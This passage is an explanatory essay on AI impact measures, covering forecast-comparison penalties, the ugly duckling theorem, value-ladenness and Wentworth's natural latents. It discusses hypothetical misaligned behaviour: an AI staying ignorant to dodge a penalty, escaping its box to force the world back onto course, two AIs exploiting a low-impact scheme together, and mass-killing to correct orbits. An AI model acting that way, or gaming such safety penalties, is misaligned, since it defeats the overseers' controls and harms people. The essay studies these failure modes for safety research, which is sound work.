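Negligence law is also limited to predictable harm. Abungu (2026) explains that a defendant is liable only if the injury was a foreseeable result of a breach of duty, since it would be unfair to hold someone accountable for a freak accident. Abungu adds that foreseeability becomes a difficult question when an autonomous AI agent directly causes the harm. Because the penalty depends on what the AI did predict rather than what someone could have predicted, an AI that avoids learning about its effects would do better under the penalty than under the legal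 test.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe another measure that relies less on what the AI knows. They consider a person who might have lived in nineteenth-century London. If nobody today could tell from all the evidence whether that person existed, the person's impact was presumably very low. For an AI, they imagine an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power examining data about the world one piece at a time, perhaps 50 years later. They ask what fraction of the data the reasoner would need before the evidence was ten times as likely with the AI on as with it off, or the reverse. A smaller fraction means a greater impact.

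The ideal reasoner would probably notice that a town had been poisoned even if the AI had never tested the chemical, so this measure gives the AI less incentive to stay ignorant. However, the AI still has to estimate what the ideal reasoner would find, and it may be wrong about that for the same reason it was wrong about the chemical.

### What happens when the forecasts improve

Armstrong and Levinstein say that an AI's limits make their approach easier. If the AI can't predict an event precisely, its two forecasts are likely to be closer together, which helps separate small accidental impacts from large deliberate ones. But the same action can therefore go from low to high impact merely because the AI has become better at prediction.

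As a simplified model, suppose a hurricane strikes a city if an odd number of 1,000 small disturbances occur, and the AI causes one of them. If the AI is 99% sure whether each of the other 999 occurs, its action changes the forecast probability of a strike by 0.98⁹⁹⁹, or about two billionths. If its chance of error for each one falls to one in a million, the change is about 0.998.

In an interview on AXRP (2021), Daniel Filan asked Victoria Krakovna how a butterfly that changes the world's weather differs from someone who deliberately sends a hurricane to an important city, except that people care more about one than the other. Comparing forecasts is one way to distinguish them, because an agent can't aim a hurricane without predicting where it will go, and the penalty reflects that prediction. Park adds that setting the weather in advance would require god-like control over its initial state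 and a god-like ability to predict which states lead to which outcomes.

Steering a voter might take much less. Suppose the cook predicts that Alice has a 0.7 chance of winning the election if it serves apricots, and would have a 0.5 chance if the AI were off. The measured impact of the apricots is 0.2. This measurement seems reasonable even though many other things could have swung the election, because a cook that could repeatedly shift the odds this much would have a lot of influence over who governs.

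The repair fails when the AI predicts too well. Suppose it knows that the hurricane will strike region 3 if the AI is off, an empty desert if the AI does its job normally, and a city if the AI aims the hurricane there. Doing its job and attacking the city each raise the probability that the hurricane strikes some region from 0 to 1, so both score 1. The forecasts now differ wherever the actual worlds do, and the penalty gives the AI no reason to prefer the desert.

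Computing the penalty with a weaker forecaster doesn't solve this. If the weaker forecaster gives every region a probability of 0.01 whatever the AI does, the AI can use its own better forecasts to aim the hurricane without penalty. If the forecaster is as good as the AI, the penalty applies to aiming the hurricane, but also to every accidental effect the AI can foresee.

Changing the variable helps more. Suppose 5 of the 100 regions contain cities, and the list records only whether the hurricane hits a city. An accidental change of path then alters the variable with probability 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.1, while aiming at a city alters it with probability 0.95. Even with perfect forecasts, the penalty would usually distinguish the two, but only because the designer chose a variable that reflects what people care about. Krakovna similarly told Filan that a useful impact measure probably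 can't be independent of human values.

### Forcing the world back onto its expected path

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raised a different objection to Armstrong's 2012 sketch. He argued that an AI with a large enough penalty would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its butterfly effects, forcing the world onto the path it would have taken without the AI. In his example, an AI answers "yes" to a mathematical question. Seeing the answer makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI realises this, escapes from its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

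Comparing the forecasts separately answers the objection for unpredictable effects. If the AI can't predict what the sneeze will do, the probability of a hurricane in Florida is the same in both forecasts. The AI then has no difference to cancel, and taking control of the weather would only create one.

Yudkowsky replied that a single predictable effect would be enough. His example was an AI whose answer leads a researcher to break up with their partner, and which then goes to extreme lengths to reunite them. The AI would need to know something about the couple to predict the breakup, but it wouldn't need to be able to predict the weather.

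Whether the AI would do this depends on how the penalty treats the takeover itself. Suppose a correct answer is worth 0.3, the penalty weight μ is 1, and the AI predicts that answering will lower the probability of a hurricane in Florida by 0.9. If it answers and does nothing more, it gets 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. It gets 0 for staying silent, assuming the baseline is a world in which a random event erases its answer, as in Armstrong's sketch.

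Suppose the AI answers and then builds machines that restore the hurricane. If the measure uses only the final state, as Griffin and colleagues' does, the penalty disappears and the AI gets 0.3, so this is its best option. If the measure uses the largest deviation at any moment, and the machines change some variable on the list by nearly 1, the AI gets about −0.7, so its best option is to stay silent.

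The penalty can therefore stop the takeover before it starts, as Armstrong and Levinstein intended, but only if the list includes something that the machines disturb early on. If they disturb nothing on the list, the AI again gets 0.3 for answering and taking control. A suitable list removes the AI's incentive to take over, but an AI that can foresee large effects from most of its answers will rarely answer anything.

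## What makes a variable relevant

Someone has to choose the billions of variables on Armstrong and Levinstein's list, the features in a distance measure, and the carpets and doors a robot may ask about. An impact measure would be much more useful if an agent could find the relevant variables without knowing what people value. Otherwise, designers have to teach the agent human values first, which impact measures were supposed to make unnecessary.

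### Counting every feature

One way to avoid choosing variables is to count all of them. A feature here is any yes-or-no property of the world. Each feature corresponds to the set of states that have the property, so a world with n possible states has 2ⁿ features. The deviation measure is the number of features on which the actual and baseline states differ.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that this number is the same for any two distinct states. The result is called the ugly duckling theorem, after Hans Christian Andersen's story, because by this count a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

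A feature tells two states x and y apart if its set contains exactly one of them. There are 2 ways to choose which one. Each of the other n − 2 states can be in the set or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² possibilities. So 2 × 2ⁿ⁻² = 2ⁿ⁻¹ features tell x and y apart, which is exactly half of all features, for any choice of x and y.

The room with a vase and a door has four states, so it has 16 features. Four of them include "intact, closed" but not "intact, open", and another four include "intact, open" but not "intact, closed". These two states therefore differ on 8 features, and so does every other pair.

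Nobody would think of most of the 16 features. One such feature, which we can call "match", is true if the vase is intact and the door closed, or if the vase is broken and the door open. The table shows how many features change when the room starts with the vase intact and the door closed.

| What happens | Vase and door | Vase, door and match | Door and match | All 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
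| Door opens | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Vase breaks | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

If the list contains only the vase and the door, changing both counts as a larger change than changing only one. Adding "match" to the list makes all three changes count equally. A penalty that counts every feature saturates just as one that counts atoms does, because any change gets the maximum score.

Giving the features unequal weights can fix this, but only if the weights favour some states over others. For example, giving more weight to features that are true in fewer states doesn't help. In the room, every pair of states differs on two of the one-state features, four of the two-state features and two of the three-state features, so every pair still has the same total. A similar count gives equal totals for any number of states.

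The theorem therefore shows that a useful measure needs some bias towards particular features, but not that this bias has to come from human values. The laws of physics also distinguish between states, and Wentworth's natural abstractions are an attempt to derive the bias from those laws.

### Grue

Excluding features like "match" because they look artificial would require a way to tell which features are natural, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard that is. He called an object *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. *Bleen* is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined after the date.

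Grue seems suspicious because its definition mentions a date and joins two conditions with "or". But someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" could say the same about green, which they would define as "grue if examined before the date, or bleen otherwise".

The same swap works in the room. If we start with the door and "match", then "the vase is intact" becomes the contrived feature, true if the door is closed and there is a match, or if the door is open and there is no match. Both lists contain two yes-or-no variables and identify all four states, but they give different impact scores. Measured over the door and "match", opening the door scores 2, while opening it and breaking the vase scores 1. A robot that had already opened the door could halve its penalty by breaking the vase.

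Armstrong and Levinstein ran into this problem while trying to get a large, useful effect out of two low-impact AIs. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI, Alice, calculates the x-coordinate for aiming the laser, and another, Bob, calculates the y-coordinate. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses even with the one coordinate, so supplying it counts as low impact. In fact both AIs are on, so the laser hits the asteroid.

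The scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can walk around and notice each other. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore considered having each AI learn general concepts of low impact, such as not filling the universe with self-replicating probes, from worlds in which the other is off, and then apply them when the other is on. But those worlds are equally consistent with a concept of low impact in which nothing happens if the other AI is off and a nuclear war starts if it is on. They wanted to exclude this concept as artificial but found no easy way to do it.

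Grue is compatible with some features being better than others for some purposes. In the room, a hard enough knock breaks the vase whether the door is open or closed, but whether it creates or destroys a match depends on the door. This is a reason, independent of what people want, to prefer the vase to "match". However, the same reason applies to a soap bubble, which also bursts whether the door is open or closed, and few people would want a robot to detour around one.

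### Large physical objects

Another possible criterion is physical size. The measure would track macroscopic objects such as animals, mountains, planets and galaxies, and ignore anything too small to see. Naiff and Goel reject this, citing an example from Armstrong. Suppose an AI realises that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that within a billion years this will noticeably change the orbits of the planets. By this measure, killing everyone on Earth is a trivial change compared with displacing that much mass, so an AI minimising it might kill everyone if that helped it to correct the orbits.

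If the measure multiplies mass by distance moved, shifting the Earth by one metre counts as much as moving all of humanity about 100 times the distance to the Sun. The Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, while eight billion people averaging about 50 kilograms have a total mass of about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms.

The solar system is too chaotic for anyone to predict planetary orbits that far ahead, so a measure that compares forecasts might give the AI's push a score of nearly zero. But the same point holds for changes that are easy to predict. An AI that moves a billion tonnes of sand along an empty stretch of seabed displaces more than twice the mass of all living people, and it can easily predict that it will do so.

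Armstrong argued more broadly that the size of a change doesn't determine its importance. People are indifferent to some very large changes, such as chaotic shifts in the weather, but care intensely about some physically small ones, such as who owns what, which ideas survive, and whether someone makes a key invention.

### The argument that relevance depends on values

These examples support a general argument against impact measures:

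1. A useful impact measure has to count some differences between worlds and ignore others.
2. No purely physical or mathematical criterion picks out the differences that people care about.
3. An agent therefore needs information about what people care about in order to pick them out.
4. This information is too complicated for designers to write down, so the agent has to learn it.
5. Learning it means learning human values, so an impact measure depends on the value learning it was meant to avoid.

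The usual term for such a category is *value-laden*: an agent can't draw its boundaries reliably without knowing a lot about human goals.

The ugly duckling theorem supports the first premise. The second is less certain, because showing that atoms, mass and a count of all features fail as criteria doesn't prove that every other criterion would. Proposed counterexamples include natural abstractions and attainable utility, which measures changes in what an agent can achieve.

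Yudkowsky's version of the argument focuses on the fourth premise. He says the question of which variables matter has high algorithmic complexity, meaning even the shortest program that answers it would be long. He also says the boundaries have "Humean" degrees of freedom, after the philosopher David Hume. Two people could agree on all the facts and still draw the boundaries differently because they want different things.

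He illustrates this with an AI that has to paint every car pink. People will notice that their cars are pink, which is acceptable. But the paint might also contain tiny machines that keep copying themselves and eat bystanders. If the penalty exempted all consequences of the finished task, it would exempt the machines too. Exempting only the acceptable consequences would require the AI to know which they are, and then the designers might as well have asked it to avoid bad effects rather than large ones.

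Yudkowsky considers separating the two cases without mentioning values, by exempting from the penalty any consequences that are typical of completing the task. Most ways of painting a car pink lead to its owner noticing, and only a few lead to self-copying machines. But this exemption goes wrong if an AI has to shut down a nuclear power plant and shutdowns typically release some radioactivity, because people would still want the AI to release as little as it could.

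He leaves open the possibility that the approach could work. "Have few side effects" might still have a simpler core than "have no bad effects", simple enough for an AI to learn from a manageable amount of training. Even a measure that couldn't tell good effects from bad could help list a plan's largest effects for people to check before the AI went ahead. That would work only if the effects they cared about came near the top, and a measure based on mass would put the sand first.

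Krakovna raised a similar worry about measures that make no reference to values. She expected heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules to dominate their scores in the real world. An agent that couldn't perceive air molecules would avoid this. But people also find some important things hard to perceive, such as Krakovna's example of poisonous gas in a room. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so an agent limited to human senses would put a room full of it in the same cell as a room full of clean air.

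The designer could let the agent perceive everything but compute the penalty only over coarse variables. The agent could then detect the gas, predict that someone would die, and receive a penalty because "this person is alive" is on the list of penalized variables. This would probably work, but somebody has to put that variable on the list and leave out the positions of the molecules.

Filan thought an impact measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use when they judge how good the world is. Getting that description would probably take as much human input as value learning does. Once designers had it, they could have the AI learn human values instead of penalizing its impact. He called this an impression rather than a firm belief, since other competent people disagreed.

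### The case for a measure without values

Alex Turner, the AI safety researcher who developed attainable utility preservation, listed properties that a good impact measure should have. Two of them contradict the argument above. The measure should be *value-agnostic*, meaning it doesn't depend on human values, and *representation-agnostic*, meaning it gives roughly the same score however the agent describes the world.

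Turner defends the first property by arguing that designers want an impact measure mainly in case value learning fails. If the measure itself relies on value learning, one mistake can defeat both. Suppose an AI has wrongly learned that people don't mind losing their privacy. It may then publish someone's letters to complete a task, and a penalty based on the same mistaken values will not discourage it.

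His argument for the second is that changing a description doesn't change what happened, so an agent shouldn't be able to reduce its impact by renaming things. The measure over the door and "match" fails this test because it ranks the three changes differently from the measure over the vase and the door.

Turner also hoped that the measure would work in any environment a computer could simulate, and that people, aliens and intelligent patterns in a simple computer world would all agree on it. He later withdrew his support for this way of grading impact measures, but his reason for wanting a measure independent of value learning is still good.

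The ugly duckling theorem shows the limit of representation-agnosticism. Suppose a measure uses only whether two states are the same or different. Renaming the states then changes nothing the measure uses. Since any pair of distinct states can be renamed to any other such pair, the measure must give all of these pairs the same score. To be useful while satisfying both of Turner's demands, a measure must rely on some other fact about the states, such as which of them can lead to which.

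In the room, the robot can open and close the door, but it can't repair the vase. This difference doesn't depend on human values or on how we name the states, so a measure could use it to penalise breaking the vase more than opening the door. The same measure would also penalise bursting a soap bubble. Turner's solution was to measure changes in what the agent can achieve instead of comparing states of the world.

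### Learning impact instead of value

Krakovna thought Turner's first demand was stronger than necessary. In her view, an impact measure doesn't have to be free of values, as long as it is easier to design than a complete account of what people want. She thought one existing method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, plausibly met this standard. The method infers people's preferences from the state in which the agent finds the world. For instance, an intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it. The agent learns what amounts to an impact measure without anyone giving it instructions.

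Another proposal, from a researcher who posts as Vaniver, is to teach the AI an ontology instead of a utility function. To do this, one asks people how different two situations are, or in what ways they differ, rather than which is better.

How different two situations are and which one is better can have quite different answers. Suppose an AI replaces someone's house with another that they like equally well. The two situations are equally good but very different, and most people would expect the AI to ask first. Conversely, someone who loves a vase and someone who hates it might agree on how much difference its absence makes. Judging difference is therefore easier in one respect, because people don't have to say which direction is good. They still have to convey which differences count, however, and Vaniver conceded that the main obstacles to teaching an AI human values remain.

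Naiff and Goel also accept that impact depends on values, but they give several reasons why impact may be easier to learn than values. One is that features can be loose proxies, like the Moon in their earlier example. Another is that the measure doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. It has to be accurate for actions with an impact below some tolerance ε, because the agent is supposed to stay among those. For actions with a larger impact, it only has to be good enough to steer the agent back, so it makes little difference whether a war scores 1,000 or 10,000.

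This is an advantage, but the measure has to be accurate over a larger region than it first appears. An agent looks for actions that the learned measure scores low, including harmful actions scored too low by mistake. Suppose the measure gives a high score to all but one in a million harmful plans, and an agent considers ten million of them. About ten will get a low score. If those also earn more reward than the safe plans, the agent will choose one of them. The measure therefore has to keep every harmful plan out of the low-impact region, however strange the plan.

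Naiff and Goel also argue that if the measure overstates an action's impact, the agent becomes less useful but not more dangerous. This is true if the agent refuses every action above the tolerance and can safely do nothing, but it can be false if the agent weighs impact against reward.

In the box example, suppose the detour crosses a rug, and an overcautious measure gives crossing it an impact of 1, the same as breaking the vase. With μ = 0.1, the penalty lowers the direct route from 0.95 to 0.85 and the detour from 0.93 to 0.83. Because the measure wrongly penalizes the detour, the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. With a strict tolerance of, say, 0.5, the robot would reject both routes and stay where it was.

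Naiff and Goel's last reason is that people agree more about impact than about value. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful but disagreed about whether it was good. When people disagree about impact, their cautious rule is to count an act as impactful if anyone considers it so. There is no equally simple rule for disagreements about what is good.

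People probably agree most about the relevance of wars and disasters, where a mistake would be worst. They agree less about smaller matters. Naiff and Goel mention private blasphemy, which may seem very serious to a believer but not to someone who has lost their faith.

Still, these reasons weaken the last step of the argument against impact measures. An agent can need some information about values without needing all of it. For example, it may need to know that people would mind losing a vase, which is a small part of knowing how they want to live.

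### How much the agent has to know

Armstrong thinks the part an agent needs is large. He considers Yudkowsky's test task, in which a powerful AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate without doing anything dangerous. Suppose the AI releases tiny robots that gather materials without disturbing anyone. When the strawberries are finished, the AI still has to decide whether people may use the robots, and which people. Either decision could change the world, and no neutral standard determines which change is smaller.

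Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Armstrong had shown only that a safe AI needs some information about human values. He considered this a weak conclusion because a capable AI will have such information anyway. GPT-3, an early large language model, already contained a great deal of it. Shah thought an AI could handle the rest by behaving like a well-meaning personal assistant. Armstrong gave the example of an AI whose actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy. Shah answered that the AI should describe both options to them, explain the consequences and ask which they want. If their answer depends on how the AI frames the question, it should ask them how they would like it framed.

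Shah's reply greatly reduces what designers have to build in, but it doesn't remove the need to pick out relevant variables, because an assistant has to know what to ask about. It would be useless if it asked permission before disturbing the air, and dangerous if it never mentioned the tiny robots. Still, recognising that something deserves a question is easier than knowing the right answer.

A related disagreement concerned *semantic structure*, or information about what the parts of a state are, such as that one moving shape is a pedestrian and another a pigeon. It began with a problem about baselines. Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), describes an agent driving along a straight road towards a red light in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. As with the front door left open in the shopping example, the stepwise inaction baseline gives the agent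 no reason to brake, even if it is about to hit a pedestrian.

Armstrong commented that the example showed the need for more semantic structure, because a pedestrian dying is bad while a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed, saying that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect it has set in motion, whether on a pedestrian or a pigeon, and that the deviation measure should distinguish the two. She thought a measure based on lost options could do this, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options than making the pigeon fly.

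Koen Holtman, who had also worked on measures of lost options, doubted that this would be enough. He imagined an AI that had to choose whether to drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have very particular ideas about how to weigh these lives, and he asked whether Krakovna expected to reproduce them by adjusting a few constants in a formula for lost options.

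Turner answered by separating two purposes. One is to stop a very capable AI from gaining catastrophic amounts of power. He thought a clean solution to this, if one exists, would not need semantic structure. The other is to prevent ordinary side effects, such as broken vases and dead cats. He thought a measure without explicit semantic structure could prevent many of these, but not all. It couldn't determine how many pigeons are worth a cat. It would also miss the loss of a vase on the other side of the planet, because that loss would barely affect what the agent itself can do.

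Krakovna then clarified that she hadn't meant to rule out semantic structure entirely. She wanted to use as little as possible, and expected that agents could learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. A measure could then give extra weight to states in which, for example, the cats are alive.

Holtman agreed that their views were closer than they had seemed, but he didn't think that learning the structure made the structure any smaller. If an AI's owner presses a button whenever they dislike what it does, the signal is a single bit, but that bit depends on everything the owner knows and cares about. He said the same of a penalty for moving the world too far from its current state. That state may contain only a vase and a door in a toy world, but in the real world it includes everything people have built, arranged and chosen to keep.

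## Variables that carry information over a distance

John Wentworth's theory of abstraction is meant to identify the relevant variables without asking anyone what they care about. It starts from the premise that most of what happens in one place has no predictable effect far away. When a vase falls, a person in the next room may hear the crash, but what they hear doesn't depend on the path of any particular air molecule. Wentworth proposes that the few facts that do carry over a distance are the ones people have words for.

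An early post on the theory, *What is Abstraction?*, defines an abstract description of a system as one that keeps the information needed to answer some set of questions about it and throws away the rest. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and power lines but still shows how far apart two places are. This definition is too loose, because anything counts as an abstraction of anything else if one can pick the questions to suit. Limiting the questions to those that matter to people would put values back into the definition. Wentworth's later solution is to keep whatever information helps answer questions about distant things, no matter who is asking.

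### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In his AXRP interview, Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three parts. First, many kinds of mind in our universe will arrive at roughly the same abstractions. Second, these are mostly the abstractions that people use. Third, they mostly come from information that is relevant at a distance.

If information at a distance defines the abstractions, an agent can compute the variables for an impact measure from its model of the world. If people use the same abstractions, these variables will include ones for vases and doors. If many kinds of minds use them, designers can also hope to find these variables inside the agent. Wentworth's theorems concern the role of distance, and he said they didn't yet address which agents would converge on the same abstractions.

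He did offer some evidence that people don't form their concepts arbitrarily. There are 2 to the power of a million possible million-bit pictures, and a rule for recognising apples has to classify each one. Learning the rule by brute force would take about that many labelled pictures, but a baby learns "apple" from one or two. Babies must therefore start with some idea of what a word is likely to refer to. However, babies have similar brains, so this is weaker evidence about minds in general. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis and cites an earlier post arguing that natural abstractions depend on the observer.

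Natural categories needn't have sharp edges. Filan asked Wentworth about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that whales lie at the edge of both the fish and mammal clusters, and that both clusters are real. Similarly, a chipped vase is a borderline case for "the vase is intact".

### The telephone theorem

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates one part of the world from the rest, so that the inside and the outside interact only through it. Anyone who knows the full state of the blanket learns nothing more about the outside by looking inside. The physical world has many such blankets because nothing travels faster than light, so an influence has to pass through the space around its source before it reaches anything further away.

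Let X be the contents of a room, and let B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on be blankets around it, each enclosing the one before. The *mutual information* I(X; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about X. Since B₂ learns about X only through B₁, it can't carry more information about X than B₁ does. The same holds for every later blanket, so

I(X; B₁) ≥ I(X; B₂) ≥ I(X; B₃) ≥ … ≥ 0

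Suppose the room sends out two random bits. One is noisy, with a 10% chance of flipping at each blanket, and the other never changes. The first blanket carries 0.53 bits of information about the noisy bit, the fifth carries 0.08 and the tenth carries 0.008. Every blanket carries the full 1 bit of information about the unchanging bit.

A sequence that keeps falling but can't go below zero has to level off. Once it has, each blanket carries almost the same information about X as the next. There are then summaries f₁(B₁), f₂(B₂) and so on that converge to the same value from one blanket to the next. Information that survives over a long distance is therefore carried by a quantity that is conserved along the way. Wentworth calls this the telephone theorem.

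Filan asked how information could get lost in a deterministic universe. Wentworth answered that observers can't measure precisely enough to keep track of it. Someone with a ruler can't tell whether a billiard ball is a nanometre to one side, and after enough collisions that nanometre determines where all the balls are. The theory therefore depends on how finely someone can measure, though it makes no reference to anyone's values.

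The infinite limit is also too far away for an impact measure. Whether a vase is whole or broken makes no noticeable difference in another galaxy. The quantities that physics conserves most reliably, such as total mass and energy, stay the same when the vase breaks. To find the variable "the vase is intact", one has to stop at some finite distance, which the theorem doesn't determine.

Wentworth connects these summaries to an older idea in statistics. A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of some data that contains everything the data reveal about the quantity of interest. For 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, and the order of the flips adds nothing. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem says that, under some technical conditions, a summary can stay the same size however many independent measurements one takes only if the data follow a distribution in the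 *exponential family*,

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(θ · T(x) − A(θ))

where T(x) is what one has to record about each measurement, θ sets how strongly T affects the probabilities, h doesn't depend on θ, and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Coin flips, the normal distribution and the Boltzmann distribution of energies in a gas all have this form. Wentworth extended the theorem from independent measurements to networks of causes, and took it as a hint that natural abstractions go with distributions of this kind. He also hoped to prove that they always do, but that proof failed.

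### Natural latents

Wentworth and David Lorell later developed a version of the theory that needs no blankets or infinite limits. A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts with two or more separate parts of the world, X₁, …, Xₙ, and calls a latent Λ *natural* over these parts if it satisfies two conditions.

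The first is *mediation*. Once one knows Λ, the parts are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. With two parts, the approximate version is

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε

which means that the parts share at most ε bits beyond what Λ explains. With more parts, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in bits of how far one distribution is from another. Here it compares the true distribution with one in which the parts are independent given Λ.

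The second condition is *redundancy*. Each part is enough by itself to determine Λ. The approximate version is

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i

where H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after one has seen part i.

A gas at equilibrium illustrates both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and chaos makes the molecules in well-separated chunks approximately independent once the temperature is known. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks. The position of a single molecule isn't, because the other chunks contain almost no information about it.

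Many systems have no natural latent. A system with two parts has an exact natural latent only if some feature of the first part always equals some feature of the second, and the parts are otherwise independent.

### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 0.3 or a 0.7 chance of heads, and someone flips it 100 times. The bias carries 1 bit of information. The flips are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly.

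The best guess of the bias is 0.7 if most flips are heads and 0.3 if most are tails, with a random choice after a tie. This guess is wrong about once in 64,000 times. Guessing from any 99 of the flips gives the same error rate, because the hundredth can at most turn a lead of one into a tie.

Earlier versions of the theory required only this kind of survival. The 2025 version requires each part alone to determine the latent, which a single flip can't do. After one flip, the best guess is still wrong 30% of the time, and 0.88 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain.

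Grouping the flips solves this problem. If the first 50 flips are one part and the last 50 the other, a guess of the bias from either half is wrong about one time in 600. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.0064 bits, so the bias is a natural latent over the two halves, with a small error. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* recommends the same step for rolls of a biased die, and notes that matching the latents of two agents takes only two or three such groups.

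In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin can have any bias between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree unless the bias is close to one half. On average, knowing the second batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the first.

### What two agents are guaranteed to share

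Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy.

In the exact case, Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so one can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent once his latent is known. The two results must then also be independent given his latent. Two quantities that always agree can be independent only if neither varies, so Bob's latent must determine Alice's latent.

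In the approximate case, the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the two halves of the coin flips, this is about 0.013 bits. If both agents' latents are natural, each approximately determines the other. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* adds that a natural latent is both the smallest summary of what one part reveals about the other and the largest piece of information one can calculate from either part alone.

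The second theorem is that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially explains everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. He could also use X₂. So if Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in every case, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a separate proof of the first theorem.

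Some related results had errors. An earlier version of the theory used *stochastic* natural latents, where each part must give as much information about the latent as all the parts together, but some uncertainty can remain. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one, which the parts determine. They offered a bounty for a proof and then published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step was invalid and they couldn't repair it, but a year later they announced a new proof. An error bound in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* also failed. The 2025 theorems avoid the problem by requiring deterministic latents. In the post presenting *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell called their earlier paper mediocre, mainly because it had used stochastic latents.

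A more important limitation is that the agents have to make the same predictions, not just similar ones. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (johnswentworth, 2024), Wentworth warned that the guarantee can fail if a tiny amount of another distribution is mixed into an agent's predictions. Suppose a printer produces two random files of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the second file is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Alice's natural latent is the million-bit content of the file and Bob's is empty.

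Alice and Bob would soon agree about a printer they could watch, because a single pair of printouts would settle the question. The failure matters more for events that neither has seen before, which include most of the disasters an impact measure is meant to prevent.

### An impact measure over latents

Neither *Natural Latents* nor Wentworth's interview contains a formula for impact. The theorems give conditions for choosing variables, and the idea of comparing forecasts comes from Armstrong and Levinstein. The following is a sketch of how the two could be combined.

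First, divide the world into parts. Second, find the natural latents Λ₁, …, Λₖ over groups of these parts. Third, forecast each latent with the agent's action and with the baseline, and take the largest difference,

R = max over j of ½ Σ |P(Λⱼ = λ | action) − P(Λⱼ = λ | baseline)|

where the sum runs over all values λ that Λⱼ can take. This is the total variation distance, computed for one latent at a time so that a long list doesn't saturate it.

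In the room with the vase, the parts could be small regions of space, each observed at noon and again at one o'clock. Wentworth and Lorell describe a general case in which some features of a system persist over a period while the rest scramble completely. The persistent features are approximately a natural latent between the start and the end of the period. In the region around the vase, whether the glass is whole is a persistent feature, but the arrangement of the air molecules isn't. The latents therefore include "the vase is intact", and stirring the air adds almost nothing to the measured impact.

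This also solves two problems from the discussion of value-laden categories. A soap bubble will have burst by one o'clock whatever the robot does, so the measure doesn't count it over an hour. The contrived feature "match", which depends on both the vase and the door, is not a latent for either region because one can't infer it from the glass alone or the door alone. Both results hold without anyone having to specify that people value vases or that "match" is artificial.

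With only the vase and the door as latents, the careful robot scores 0.02 and the careless one 0.63, the same scores as with a list written by hand. A weight of μ = 0.1 is again enough to make the robot take the detour.

However, the real list would be much longer. As with a hand-written list, the designer would have to exempt the position of the box. If the floor is dusty, both routes also leave footprints that last for days. Few people would mind them, but the footprints persist as reliably as the vase does. Both routes therefore score nearly 1, and the robot takes the direct route through the vase.

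An impact measure could give more weight to latents that can be read from more places. A broken vase would then count for more than a footprint, because the vase is visible from all over the room and the footprint only from nearby. But this rule would also give a bright poster more weight than a signed will in a drawer, even though the will matters more.

The choice of model causes another difficulty. If the agent already knows that the vase is intact at noon and expects it to stay that way, "the vase is intact" carries almost no information, and leaving it out adds almost no error. The agent therefore has to find the latents using a general model of rooms, in which vases are sometimes whole and sometimes broken, before it forecasts this room's future. Even then, the latents can leave out rare events. If only one room in a million contains a broken vase, the variable carries about 0.00002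 bits, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.0064 bits, as in the coin example, could drop it.

### Who chooses the parts

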